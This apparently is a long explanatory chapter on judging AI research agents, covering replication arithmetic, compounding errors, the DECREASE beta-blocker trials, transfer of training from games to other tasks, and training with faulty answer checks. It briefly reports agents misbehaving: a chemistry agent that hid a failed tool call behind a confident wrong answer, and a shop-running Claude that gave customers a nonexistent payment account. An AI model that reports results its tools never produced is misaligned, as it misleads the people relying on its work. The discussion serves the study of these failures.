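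The main assumption behind the table's figures is that the two studies' errors are independent. But a compound that glows at the wrong wavelength, for example, could make an assay look positive every time. Suppose half of the 45 false findings come from such a fault and the replication shares it. About 24 false findings then pass replication along with the 64 true ones, so only 73% of replicated findings are true. A third study with the same fault would lower the figure to 69%, because it would lose another fifth of the true findings and keep nearly all of the remaining false ones.

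A replication therefore adds the most evidence when it uses a different instrument, laboratory or method, and rerunning the agent on the same data adds little. The calculation also assumes that the team reports every replication, including failures, and doesn't keep adjusting the analysis to make the second study agree with the first. Confirmatory designs exist largely to enforce both conditions.

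### Why a wrong conclusion costs more than a lost game

A lost game of Go has no effect on the next one, but other researchers may base their next experiments on a wrong scientific conclusion, and the loss C then includes their wasted work. If a project depends on three independent findings that are each 64% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is 26%. If each is 97% likely, the chance is about 90%.

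Errors compound within a single agent's run. If each step is 95% reliable and the result needs 20 correct steps in a row, the chance of success is 0.95^20, or 36%. At 99% per step it is 82%, and to reach 95% overall, each step must be right about 99.7% of the time. *Mozi* (2026), which describes an agent system for drug discovery, gives an example in which an agent picks a version of a protein that plays no part in the disease. Every later search for molecules that bind to it is worthless, however well the agent does it. The system therefore splits the work into stages and requires the results to pass a quality check before the next stage begins.

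This arithmetic is pessimistic because it assumes that every error is fatal and goes uncorrected. If a check at each step caught and fixed four in five errors, per-step reliability would rise from 95% to 99%, and the chance of finishing 20 steps correctly would rise from 36% to 82%.

*An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026), an article in the trade publication PharmaVoice, describes what can happen without such a check. In its opening example, a chemistry agent made a small error while determining whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver and bile ducts. The agent kept going and based its next decisions on the wrong answer.

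Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *ChemToolAgent*, published the full record of a failure on a question of this kind. Their agent, running on GPT-4o, received two glaucoma drugs, timolol and brinzolamide, written as a line of text in a chemical notation called SMILES. It then went wrong as follows:

1. The agent sent the text to a tool that predicts side effects, but put the word "SMILES:" in front of it. The tool returned an error, because the input was no longer a valid molecule.
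2. The agent concluded that the molecule itself was at fault. It tried to repair the notation with another tool, made the same mistake and got the same error.
3. It gave up on the notation and asked a general-purpose language model about "a compound with both isothiazolone and sulfonamide-like structures". Neither drug contains an isothiazolone.
4. The language model replied with general cautions about possible toxicity and advised monitoring the liver.
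5. The agent took this as evidence of a side effect and answered yes. The correct answer was no.

The tool reported the error, but the agent misread its cause and replaced a specific question with a vague one about a different chemical. Someone who read only the final answer would have seen no sign that the side-effect tool never ran.

Such slips were rare even in 2024. Faulty tool outputs caused over 99% of the agent's 102 failures on specialised chemistry tasks, and current models are far more capable. But stronger agents make errors that are harder to spot. *TxBench-PP* (2026), a test of agents on decisions made before a drug reaches human trials, includes a manual review of 1,834 failed runs. The stronger models usually failed after doing substantial work with their tools. When the reviewers could identify a scientific error, it was one of method or calibration 71% of the time. In one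 run, the agent analysed an experiment that switches genes off to find those that cells need to survive. It did not discard the molecular guides that match several places in the genome, so its list included many genes that only looked essential. The analysis ran without crashing, and a team that chose drug targets from the list would have had no warning of the error.

A molecule's description can also change as it passes between tools. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists lost information about a molecule's three-dimensional arrangement, missing hydrogen atoms and mistaken units among the ways a workflow can fail, and recommends testing whether an agent still has the same molecule at the end. A test that compares only formula or weight would miss a switch to an isomer, which has the same atoms in a different arrangement. In *Crucible* (2026), which tested 14 models on chemistry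 research tasks, the most common error in the analysis stage was assigning the right molecular formula to the wrong isomer.

An overall accuracy score can also hide this sort of change. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) examined an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol that used another program's predictions to decide which of 2,009 compounds to test for blocking hERG, a heart-cell channel whose blockage can cause dangerous heart rhythms. In one of two fault conditions, altered predictions changed the agent's decisions in six of eight cases about which compounds could skip the test. Its separate list of 402 compounds to measure first also changed in six of eight cases. Every swap on that list replaced one known blocker with another, so the list still contained 351 known blockers and a score based on that total would not have changed.

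In *Tracing the Cascade*, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many failures come from an early false claim. Their agent failed on 141 of 346 questions about proteins. When they replaced false claims in its reasoning with correct ones and let it continue, they fixed 65 of those failures. Corrections worked in 33 of 68 cases where the agent had the right evidence but linked it to the wrong answer, and in 13 of 36 where it had a fact wrong. They conclude that false facts are harder to repair because later steps build on them. With so few cases, the difference could be chance, and some of the 65 repairs may be luck, since the method allowed several attempts. The study also found that models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning, so multiplying the reliabilities of the steps gives only a rough indication of the risk of failure.

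### The DECREASE trials

Medicine has a well-documented case of many people acting on wrong findings. Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure, and doctors hoped that starting them before an operation would prevent heart attacks. The first of the Dutch DECREASE trials, published in 1999, reported that they cut the rate of heart attacks and cardiac deaths from 34% to 3.4% in 112 high-risk patients. A later trial in the series, DECREASE IV, reported a fall from 6.0% to 2.1% in 1,066 patients.

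A much larger trial, POISE, suggested the opposite in 2008. For every 1,000 patients who received the beta-blocker metoprolol, about 15 avoided a heart attack, but about eight more died and five more had a stroke. European guidelines still recommended beta-blockers for high-risk patients in 2009, and the leader of the DECREASE trials chaired the group that wrote them.

Erasmus University's medical centre dismissed Don Poldermans, who had led the DECREASE trials of beta-blockers, in 2011 after its investigators found careless data collection and, in one study, fictitious data. He said his errors were unintentional. Bouri and colleagues (2014), in *Meta-analysis of secure randomised controlled trials of β-blockade to prevent perioperative death in non-cardiac surgery*, left out the DECREASE trials and combined the nine that remained, with 10,529 patients. They found that starting beta-blockers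 before surgery raised the risk of death within 30 days by 27%.

That estimate has a wide margin of error, from about 1% to 60%, and comes mostly from POISE. Some doctors argue that the dose in POISE was too high and started too close to surgery, and that a low dose started weeks earlier might be safer. Even if they are right, the benefit is still unproven, and the guidelines had recommended the treatment as if the benefit were established.

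DECREASE IV looked like the kind of replication that raises confidence in a finding from 64% to 97%. But it came from the same group as the earlier trial, so any flaw in the group's methods could affect both. A conflicting result from an independent team was available before the guidelines came out.

### When a strict standard costs more than it saves

Each additional test also rejects some true findings. With 80% power, requiring one replication discards 16 of the 80 true findings in the earlier example, and requiring a second discards another 13. If a discarded finding is that a drug works, patients go without that drug.

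The right number of replications depends on the ratio of C to B. The table shows the net benefit from the 1,000 hypotheses if the team acts on every finding that meets the requirement. The figures are in multiples of B and exclude the cost of the studies.

| Requirement | True findings accepted | False findings accepted | Net benefit if C = 9B | If C = B | If C = B/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One positive study | 80 | 45 | −325 | 35 | 76 |
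| One replication as well | 64 | 2 | 44 | 62 | 64 |
| Two replications | 51 | 0.1 | 50 | 51 | 51 |

When a mistake does nine times as much harm as a success does good, acting on single studies leads to a large net loss, and replicating each study once makes the programme worthwhile. The 125 replications produce a net benefit of 44B, so they are worth running if each costs less than about a third of B. A second replication adds only a little more and is worth running only if it costs less than a tenth of B. When a mistake does a tenth as much harm as a success does good, even a free replication makes things worse if the team drops every finding that fails it, because a finding that fails is still 27% likely to be true, well above the 9% threshold for acting on it.

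The team can keep more of the 80 true findings by running a larger replication. With 95% power instead of 80%, it would keep 76.

The same finding can also require different standards of evidence at different stages. Moving a compound from the first screen to a second laboratory test risks a day's work, so a team can reasonably advance compounds that are probably useless. Giving the compound to volunteers requires much stronger evidence.

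Some mistakes do little harm because people can reverse them, as when a programmer restores the previous version of a program, but someone has to notice the mistake first. The POISE results imply about one additional death for every 125 patients who received the drug. A surgeon whose patients were already at high risk could not have detected this increase from experience, and it took a trial of more than 8,000 people to find it.

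## Testing whether performance in games carries over

An agent that does well with exact, immediate feedback may not do well with feedback from a laboratory. A team can test the same agent under both conditions, but the comparison is easy to get wrong because a laboratory differs from a game in many ways at once. Training on a game can also raise an agent's scores elsewhere for reasons that have little to do with the game.

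### How to design a transfer test

Suppose a team wants to know how an agent would cope with the antibiotic screen. It can write a simulator with 10,000 invented compounds, decide in advance which ones kill bacteria, and let the agent choose 200 to test in each round. In the clean version, every reading is correct and arrives at once. The team then makes copies of the simulator and changes one property in each:

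- Readings vary at random around the right value.
- Dark compounds always look inactive.
- Results arrive three rounds late.
- The agent can test only 1,000 compounds in total.

The team runs the same agent, with the same instructions and tools, in every version. The score is the number of the agent's final recommended compounds that actually kill bacteria. Scoring by the readings would overrate an agent that picked compounds whose readings looked good by chance.

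If the agent finds 80 good compounds in the clean version, 76 with random variation and 35 with late results, delay is the main problem. If the team had changed everything at once, it would know only that performance fell. The team should still test combinations afterwards, since an agent may cope with delay and random variation separately but not together.

*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which tests language-model agents on twelve commercial video games, includes a comparison of this kind. The strategy game StarCraft II is normally paused while the agent thinks. Against the harder computer opponent, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every match played this way, but lost every match when the game kept running. The agents took 20 to 99 seconds per decision. There were few matches, but a fall from winning all of them to winning none is unlikely to be chance.

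Testing whether training on a game makes an agent better at other work requires a separate experiment. Researchers train one copy of a model on the game and another copy for just as long on something else, then test both on the target task. Suppose the model solves 40% of the target problems before training, 50% after the game and 48% after the other training. The game then accounts for only two of the ten percentage points gained. The other eight could come from any training, because training often teaches a model to put its answer in the form the grader expects.

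A third copy, trained directly on the target task, shows how much there was to gain. The team can then calculate

share carried over = (game-trained − control) / (target-trained − control)

If direct training reaches 68%, the share in this example is (50 − 48)/(68 − 48), or 10%.

Training also involves chance, so the team should repeat each copy's training run several times. Testing one trained copy on thousands of problems measures its performance precisely, but doesn't show what a second training run would have produced.

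Researchers have used four main designs, and a good result means something different in each.

| Design | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Train on a game, test on other tasks | The game taught something useful elsewhere | Whether the agent can handle noisy or late feedback, if the other tasks also have exact answers |
| Make the game itself noisier | The agent copes with that kind of noise | Other faults in the feedback, and other tasks |
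| Hide a scientific law in a simulator | The agent can learn from experiments instead of relying on memory | Real instruments, materials and errors |
| Run the same task in simulation and in reality | The simulator predicts real performance on that task | Which difference caused any gap |

### Gains from training on games

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images and text, on two simple games. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10-by-10 board, and the model had to name the best and worst next moves. In the rotation game, the model saw two views of an object and had to say whether it had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. A fixed rule marked each answer right or wrong. The training included no equations, diagrams or worked solutions.

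The researchers then tested the model on questions about pictures. The scores are percentages.

| Training | Mathematics | Geometry | Arithmetic and counting in 3D scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 44.8 | 54.9 |
| Snake | 49.4 | 55.0 | 82.6 |
| Snake, without reasoning hints | 48.0 | 50.1 | 80.4 |
| Imitating correct Snake answers | 38.0 | 32.1 | 71.5 |
| Snake and rotation | 50.6 | 57.1 | 81.7 |

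The best evidence that the game itself mattered comes from a control in which Xie and colleagues kept the Snake task but marked random moves as correct. The model's average stayed within about a point of the untrained model's. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning from correctly marked moves rather than from extra practice at answering questions.

The improvement was uneven, though. Scores on the 3D scenes rose by almost 28 points after Snake, while mathematics scores rose by less than two. On university-level questions from six disciplines, training on both games raised the score only from 45.7% to 47.7%.

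The instructions for Snake also included hints written by GPT-4o, such as calculating the distance to each apple. Without these hints, the model kept most of its gain on 3D scenes but lost nearly all of its gain in mathematics. It may have improved at mathematics partly because the instructions made it practise mathematical reasoning. Even so, training on the two games together improved its mathematics about as much as direct training improved another version of the same model, which scored 50.1%.

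The trained model also played seven Atari games it had not seen before, and its total score rose from 1,253 to 2,251. Adding raw points from different games lets one game dominate the total, and 700 of the extra points came from Ms. Pacman. The model's score in Pong didn't change, and in Breakout it fell from 9 to 0.

Park and colleagues trained small models to imitate good play instead of having them learn by playing. They collected about 11,000 examples from the best games of larger models such as GPT-4o, covering all twelve video games. After training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved on mathematics problems. In WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find a product that fits a request, its score rose from 0 to 8.4% on easy tasks and 12.6% on hard ones. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model showed no gain outside games, and its WebShop scores fell from 2.7% and 1.9%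 to almost zero.

Park and colleagues attribute much of the improvement they saw within the games to the model learning to issue valid commands, which alone can raise a score that starts at zero. They had no control model that imitated the same larger models on tasks other than games, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from games and how much from copying a better model.

In *GIFT*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did include a comparison model trained without games. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, games, or both. The games were tic-tac-toe, a game of choosing moves from a table of payoffs, and Who's the Spy, a party game in which players describe a word and vote on who the spy is. Four other tests covered general knowledge, writing and social reasoning.

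| Training | Average on the four tests |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4% |
| Mathematics | 52.5% |
| One game | 54.0% to 56.3%, depending on the game |
| Mathematics and all three games, mixed together | 53.0% |
| Mathematics and all three games, one at a time in rotation | 57.4% |

In Lyu and colleagues' tests, adding games to mathematics training raised the model's average score by about five points. They report an average of 42.0% for the model trained only on mathematics, which would put the gain at 15 points, but the four scores they list for that model average 52.5%. The gain also depended on how they combined the tasks. When they mixed all the tasks together, the model did slightly worse than with no training. A failed transfer test may therefore reflect the training procedure more than the game.

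Results from the smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, show why a control is necessary. Its social reasoning score rose from 27.6% to 60.7% after training on Who's the Spy, a social game. Training on mathematics alone raised it to 65.9%, so the gain from the game isn't good evidence that it taught social skills. The questions have three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%. The untrained model was probably failing to give its answers in the required form, and any training fixed that.

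### Training that doesn't help, or does harm

Even similar games may have little in common for an agent. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and in FrozenLake, the player crosses a grid without falling into holes. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) first taught a small model to predict the effects of its moves, then rewarded it for solving Sokoban puzzles. Its success rate in Sokoban rose from 16.3% to 59.8%.

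In FrozenLake, the Sokoban-trained agent succeeded in 15.9% of attempts, compared with 17.2% for the untrained model. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts was 49.2% for both. When Chen and colleagues used the same method to train the model directly on FrozenLake, it reached 70.9%. Training on Sokoban therefore produced (15.9 − 17.2)/(70.9 − 17.2), or about −2%, of the gain from direct training. These are single training runs, so the small drop could be chance, but a large benefit would have been visible. As with AlphaZero, the training method worked in both games, but the trained player did not carry over.

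Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, tested transfer between four environments: Sokoban, WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. ALFWorld has text-based household tasks, such as finding and slicing an apple, and SciWorld is a simulated science laboratory. They first gave a Llama model with 8 billion parameters some practice in every environment except Sokoban. They then trained it further in one environment at a time, with three runs for each, and tested it in all four.

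| Further training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

The agents improved a lot in the environment where they trained but got worse in the other three, in all twelve cases. With a different starting model, which had practised only in WebShop, success in Sokoban rose slightly after training elsewhere, but the other four scores fell, three of them by more than half. When Liu and colleagues say one environment produces stronger generalisation than another, they mostly mean that training in it lowered scores in other environments by less.

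Similarity to the target environment was a poor predictor of how well training carried over. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve finding and handling objects, yet training in ALFWorld cut success in SciWorld from 18% to 10%, more than training in Sokoban or WebShop did. Liu and colleagues suggest that training does less damage to performance elsewhere when the environment gives the agent more information at each step and requires longer plans. With only four environments, this pattern could easily be a coincidence.

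They therefore tested half of the idea by changing one property. They added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent read in training, without changing the task or the reward. Scores in unfamiliar environments rose in seven of nine cases. This is better evidence than the original pattern, because the training of the two agents compared differed only in those details. But in eight of the nine cases, the agent still did worse than it had before the further training.

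These losses don't necessarily contradict the gains from Snake. Xie and colleagues tested their model on single questions, while Liu and colleagues tested agents on tasks that took dozens of steps. All of these training experiments used small models, and larger ones may behave differently. The results give a team choosing an agent reason to test it again on the team's own tasks after any further training, even training that looks closely related to those tasks.

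### Training without noise for a noisy test

Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) found in *The Indoor-Training Effect* that training an agent in the same noise it will face in the real environment isn't always best. They wrote small versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, and made 60 variants with different layouts, opponents and levels of noise. In the noisy variants, a move occasionally led to a position that the normal rules would not allow.

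For each comparison, researchers trained one set of agents in the normal game and another in the noisy game, then tested both in the noisy game. In many variants, the agents trained without noise had higher scores, averaged over 500 trained agents. In another experiment, agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts.

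The agents trained in noise must have failed to find the best strategy for the noisy game in their 1,000 training games, because by definition no strategy learned in the normal game could beat it there. A likely reason is that noise makes it harder for an agent to tell which of its moves led to points.

The advantage often disappeared when the two sets of agents had tried different actions in different situations during training. An agent that never meets a situation in the clean game can't learn to handle it there. A team can check for this by recording which situations come up in the noisy environment and counting how many of them its clean simulator also produces.

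The noise changed how the game responded to moves, but the agent always received the correct number of points when Pac-Man ate a pellet. The equivalent in the antibiotic screen would be bacteria that grow unpredictably and an instrument that always measures them correctly. An agent that trains on wrong scores has a different problem, because it may learn to prefer the wrong actions. Bono and colleagues also worked mainly with simple agents that store a value for every position and move in a table, and they say the effect still needs testing with larger neural networks and outside games.

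### Scientific discovery as a game

Researchers can also make the game resemble the scientific task. In *SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), a simulator contains a hidden law, and the agent must find the formula that links the inputs to the outputs. Twenty of the laws come from the history of science. Another 24 were chosen from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training.

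Each law has an altered version with the same inputs and outputs but a different formula. For example, an exponent may change, or two inputs may interact in a new way. Each agent works under three conditions: with no observations, with a fixed set of observations, or with experiments it chooses. Zhao and colleagues then test the agent's formula on new inputs. A score of 1 means no error, and 0.5 means that the average error equals the permitted tolerance.

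With no observations, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.64 on the real historical laws. It must have recalled or guessed much of the answer, and this score would have counted as discovery in a test with only familiar laws. With four fixed observations, it scored almost 1 on the real laws and 0.44 on the altered ones. It found the exact formula for two-thirds of the real laws, but neither it nor any of the other eight models found the exact formula for any altered law.

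Zhao and colleagues conclude that familiar laws keep models from adopting unfamiliar ones. This is plausible, but the alterations may also make the formulas harder to work out from four observations, regardless of the agent's prior knowledge. The recent laws partly test this, since the models are unlikely to have memorised them. Astra still scored 0.91 on the real recent laws and 0.53 on the altered versions. Either the new laws follow patterns that the model has already learned, or the altered formulas are harder. Comparing pairs of equally complex, unfamiliar formulas would help separate these explanations.

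Choosing their own experiments helped some models and hurt others. On altered versions of the recent laws, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.09 without observations, 0.48 with four fixed ones and 0.79 when it chose its own. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.43 with the fixed observations and 0.06 when it chose its own.

This comparison changes two things at once, because agents that chose their own experiments could also run more than four. When Astra received eight fixed observations, its formula was within the tolerance in 65.3% of runs, but it solved only 30.6% within eight experiments of its own. The second figure is somewhat unfair to Astra, since it counts runs in which the agent was still experimenting as failures. But a laboratory team running expensive experiments would want to know whether a standard experimental plan would do better than the agent's own choices.

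SciGame's simulators have no measurement noise, so repeating an experiment always gives the same result. Good performance there shows that an agent can draw conclusions from correct data, but not that it would notice a faulty reading or know when to repeat a measurement.

A formula can also predict well for the wrong reasons. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 26 research problems from six fields, including neuroscience, astrophysics and the study of ice shelves. Each agent started from a puzzling observation and had four hours to run computer experiments and propose a mechanism. The benchmark measured how well the mechanism predicted new data, whether it respected basic assumptions of the field, and how many of 306 questions about scientific insights it could answer.

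| Source of the mechanism | Predictive accuracy | Insight questions answered | Problems where the mechanism broke basic assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |

The two agents predicted almost as well as the human scientists, but many of the agents' mechanisms contradicted what experts consider basic facts. A team that measured only prediction would have missed this. Such a mechanism may still be useful for predictions close to the data it was fitted to, but there is little reason to trust it under new conditions, where scientists often most need a theory.

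The gap in insight is harder to interpret. The human results come from published research, which had no four-hour limit. Geng and colleagues also based many of the questions on what human scientists had found, so an agent that proposed a different but equally good mechanism could lose points. Two language models served as judges, and a mechanism counted as breaking the basic assumptions if either one rejected it. Experts would need to review a sample of the rejected mechanisms to estimate how many were really wrong.

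### A simulated shop and a real one

Running a small shop is one of the few tasks that agents have done both in a simulation and in reality. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and tries to make money from a vending machine by ordering stock and setting prices. In the first published results, from February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, while a person who tried it once finished with $844. Some runs still went badly wrong, for example because the agent thought a delivery had arrived when it hadn't.

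Anthropic and Andon Labs then let a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, let employees talk it into discounts, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models had better tools for tracking costs and stock, and losing weeks became rare. Employees could still persuade the agents to consider bad deals. One agent was ready to fix a price for a future delivery of onions until somebody pointed out that US law bans onion futures.

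Success in the simulation didn't predict success in the first real shop, but the comparison can't show why. The model, products and tools were different, and the real customers enjoyed trying to trick the agent. The cause of the improvement in the second phase is also unclear, because Anthropic changed the models and the tools together. To separate the causes, researchers could run the same model with the same tools in both settings, then add simulated customers who bargain and lie as the real ones did.

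A simulator can be useful even if its scores are too high, as long as agents that do better in it also do better in reality. To check this, a team would have to run several agents in both settings and compare the rankings. It would also have to repeat the comparison as agents improve, because a stronger agent may find ways to make money in the simulation that would fail with real customers.

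## Training and selecting with a check that makes mistakes

Developers use a check's results to train an agent, to pick one of its attempts and to decide whether a new version is better than the old one. A faulty check can therefore change both what the agent does and what people believe about it. The damage depends on whether the mistakes are random or fall on the same outputs every time.

### How an agent learns from verdicts

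Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a common way to train language models on tasks whose answers a program can check. With GRPO, a popular algorithm for it, one round of training goes as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to a question, for example eight.
2. The check gives each answer a mark of 1 or 0.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average mark from each mark and divides by the standard deviation of the marks. If two of the eight answers pass, each of them gets about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6.
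4. The program adjusts the model so that answers with positive numbers become more likely and answers with negative numbers less likely.

If all eight answers get the same mark, every number is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Rad and colleagues worked out what happens on average when the check makes mistakes. If p is the share of the model's answers to a question that are wrong, it changes during training at the rate

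dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the size of the training steps, J is Youden's J and σ is the standard deviation of the marks. J is the only term that can be negative, so its sign determines whether training improves the model or makes it worse. When J is above 0, wrong answers disappear over time, and a noisier check only slows this. At a J of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect check. When J is below 0, the model loses abilities it had before training. The last two factors make learning fastest on questions the model gets right about half the time, and impossible on questions it never gets right.

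To test the equation, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped some of the unit tests' pass/fail results. They then measured how many of 594 new problems it solved on the first attempt, averaged over five training runs.

| J | Wrong programs that pass | Right programs that fail | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 12.8% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
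| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The model improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was 0 and collapsed when J was negative. Part of the collapse may have come from the training software, which automatically fails answers that run too long. A deteriorating model may write more of these.

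The equation also explains the gap between the two rows with a J of 0.3. On a question the model gets right 13% of the time, σ is 0.19 if the check rejects 70% of right answers, but 0.44 if it passes 70% of wrong ones. The model should therefore learn more than twice as fast from the stricter check. This advantage shrinks to nothing when the model gets half its answers right, and above that the more lenient check is better. An agent working on hard research problems will usually be right less than half the time, so the stricter check should suit it better.

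The experiment doesn't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up, because training stopped after 1,410 steps. The random flips were also less harmful to training than most real faults. A wrong program that passed on one attempt might fail on the next, whereas a test suite that leaves out an important input will pass the same wrong program every time.

### Answer keys that are wrong every time

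Other experiments with flipped rewards also found that models tolerate a lot of noise. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes one in which a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters rose from 5% to 72% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, even though the rewards were reversed for 40% of the training questions. With correct rewards it reached 76%. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) makes a similar case about programming, but its controlled tests drew new errors each time a problem came up, so they didn't cover a check that keeps making the same mistakes.

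One earlier study reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on right answers. The study counted a language model's answers as wrong if they didn't match the official key. Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined these answers in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that at least 16% were right, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the matching program didn't recognise the same answer in another form.

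Zhu and Kang trained the model again on only the 12,769 problems whose answer keys really were wrong. It scored 8 to 10 percentage points lower than with correct keys, and no better than when they rewarded it just for putting an answer in the required box. When they allowed it several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than before training. When the keys were random numbers, it scored well below its starting level even on a single attempt. Fewer wrong keys did less harm, with a loss of 1.5 points when a tenth of the keys were wrong.

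They also tested the effect of ordinary human mistakes. They found and corrected faults in 372 of 600 sampled training examples for turning questions into database queries. Five larger models, each trained once on the original examples and once on the corrected ones, scored about 6 to 12 points lower after training on the originals.

Changing the training algorithm helped much less than correcting the data. Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to plain GRPO on mathematics data with half the answer keys wrong, and none was consistently better. One of the five adjusts rewards for the check's error rates, and they gave it the exact rates. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates the error rates from a small labelled set and reports gains in programming, from 9.0% to 10.5% for one model and from 8.6% to 8.7% for another. In *VIMPO*, Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that their method lost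 less accuracy than GRPO when they flipped a quarter of the rewards, but flipped rewards may be an easier problem than wrong answer keys.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that tolerance of wrong answer keys depends on the model and the subject. They replaced some of the keys with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept most of their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the keys wrong. Llama models did worse in both subjects once half the keys were wrong, as did Qwen models on puzzles about graphs (networks of points and links).

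The equation may explain part of this disagreement, because it applies to one question at a time. Imagine that a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 30% of the time and spreads the rest over other wrong answers. If the key contains that particular wrong answer, the check rejects every right answer and passes half of the wrong ones, so J for this question is −0.5. If 30% of the keys are wrong in this way and the others are perfect, the average J is

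0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.55

On 30% of the questions, training would teach the wrong answer, and more training would reinforce it. A team that knew only the average would miss this and expect slow but steady progress.

Zhu and Kang's results fit this explanation. Their wrong keys came from mistakes the model already tended to make, and during training the model earned 149% more reward from wrong keys than from right ones. An adjustment that uses one error rate for all questions can't correct for a J that is positive on some questions and negative on others.

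But the explanation doesn't account for Qwen's success when 70% of its keys were wrong, because J was negative on most of those training questions. The average J doesn't predict the results either. The average can't be below 0 when half the keys are wrong, yet Llama's performance still suffered in that case.

A likely reason is that models don't learn each question separately. Right answers to different algebra problems use the same methods, while mistakes have less in common, so a model may learn more from a minority of right keys than from a majority of wrong ones. This depends on the model learning methods instead of memorising answers. In mathematics, Llama earned nearly the same training reward however many keys were wrong, and its written reasoning often didn't support its answers. After Rahman and colleagues trained a basic Llama model on more mathematical text and examples of worked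 reasoning, it improved during reinforcement learning even with 70% of the keys wrong.

A laboratory's measurement errors may be correlated. If an assay misreads every compound in one family the same way, an agent can learn that error as easily as it learns real chemistry.

### Choosing among attempts

A team can also use the check to choose among the agent's attempts without changing the agent. The check in the earlier example passes 90% of right attempts and 20% of wrong ones. If 10% of attempts are right, only a third of those that pass are right.

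Making ten attempts instead of one raises the chance that at least one answer passes the check from 27% to 96%, but an accepted answer is still right only one time in three. If the check passed 2% of wrong attempts instead of 20%, 83% of accepted answers would be right.

When tasks differ in difficulty, extra attempts can make results worse. For example, an agent might face 100 tasks, 50 on which half of its attempts are right and 50 on which only 1% are. For each task, it submits the first answer that passes the same check.

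| | One attempt per task | Up to 20 attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 23 | 43 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 15 | 56 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 61% | 43% |
| Net benefit if a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns | +8 | −13 |

The agent solves most of the easy tasks in the first few attempts, so the later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where nearly everything that passes the check is wrong.

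Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in the language models of the time. They checked solutions to a set of short programming problems with the original unit tests, then used a much larger set of tests to find which accepted programs were wrong. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. Weaker models also produced more wrong programs that passed the original tests, and some couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o no matter how many attempts they made.

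*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) supports the main finding by replicating the link between a model's accuracy and its false positives on three sets of programming problems. A team that hopes to save money by running a cheap model many times therefore needs a stricter check than it would with an expensive model.

Other methods do without an outside check. A team can take the model's most common answer, but *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that this works only where the most common answer is right. More attempts make it more likely that at least one answer is right, but not that the vote will pick it. A model can also compare its own answers and choose between them. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026), the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B's choices on programming problems levelled off as it used more computing to make them, and on competition mathematics it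 stayed well below that of a perfect selector. More computing alone didn't raise the limit, but arranging the comparisons differently raised the model's best accuracy in mathematics by eight points over an earlier method.

Formal mathematics mostly avoids the problem because the proof checker Lean accepts almost no wrong proofs, so few of the accepted proofs are wrong even when most of a system's attempts fail.

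### Why the highest score is too high

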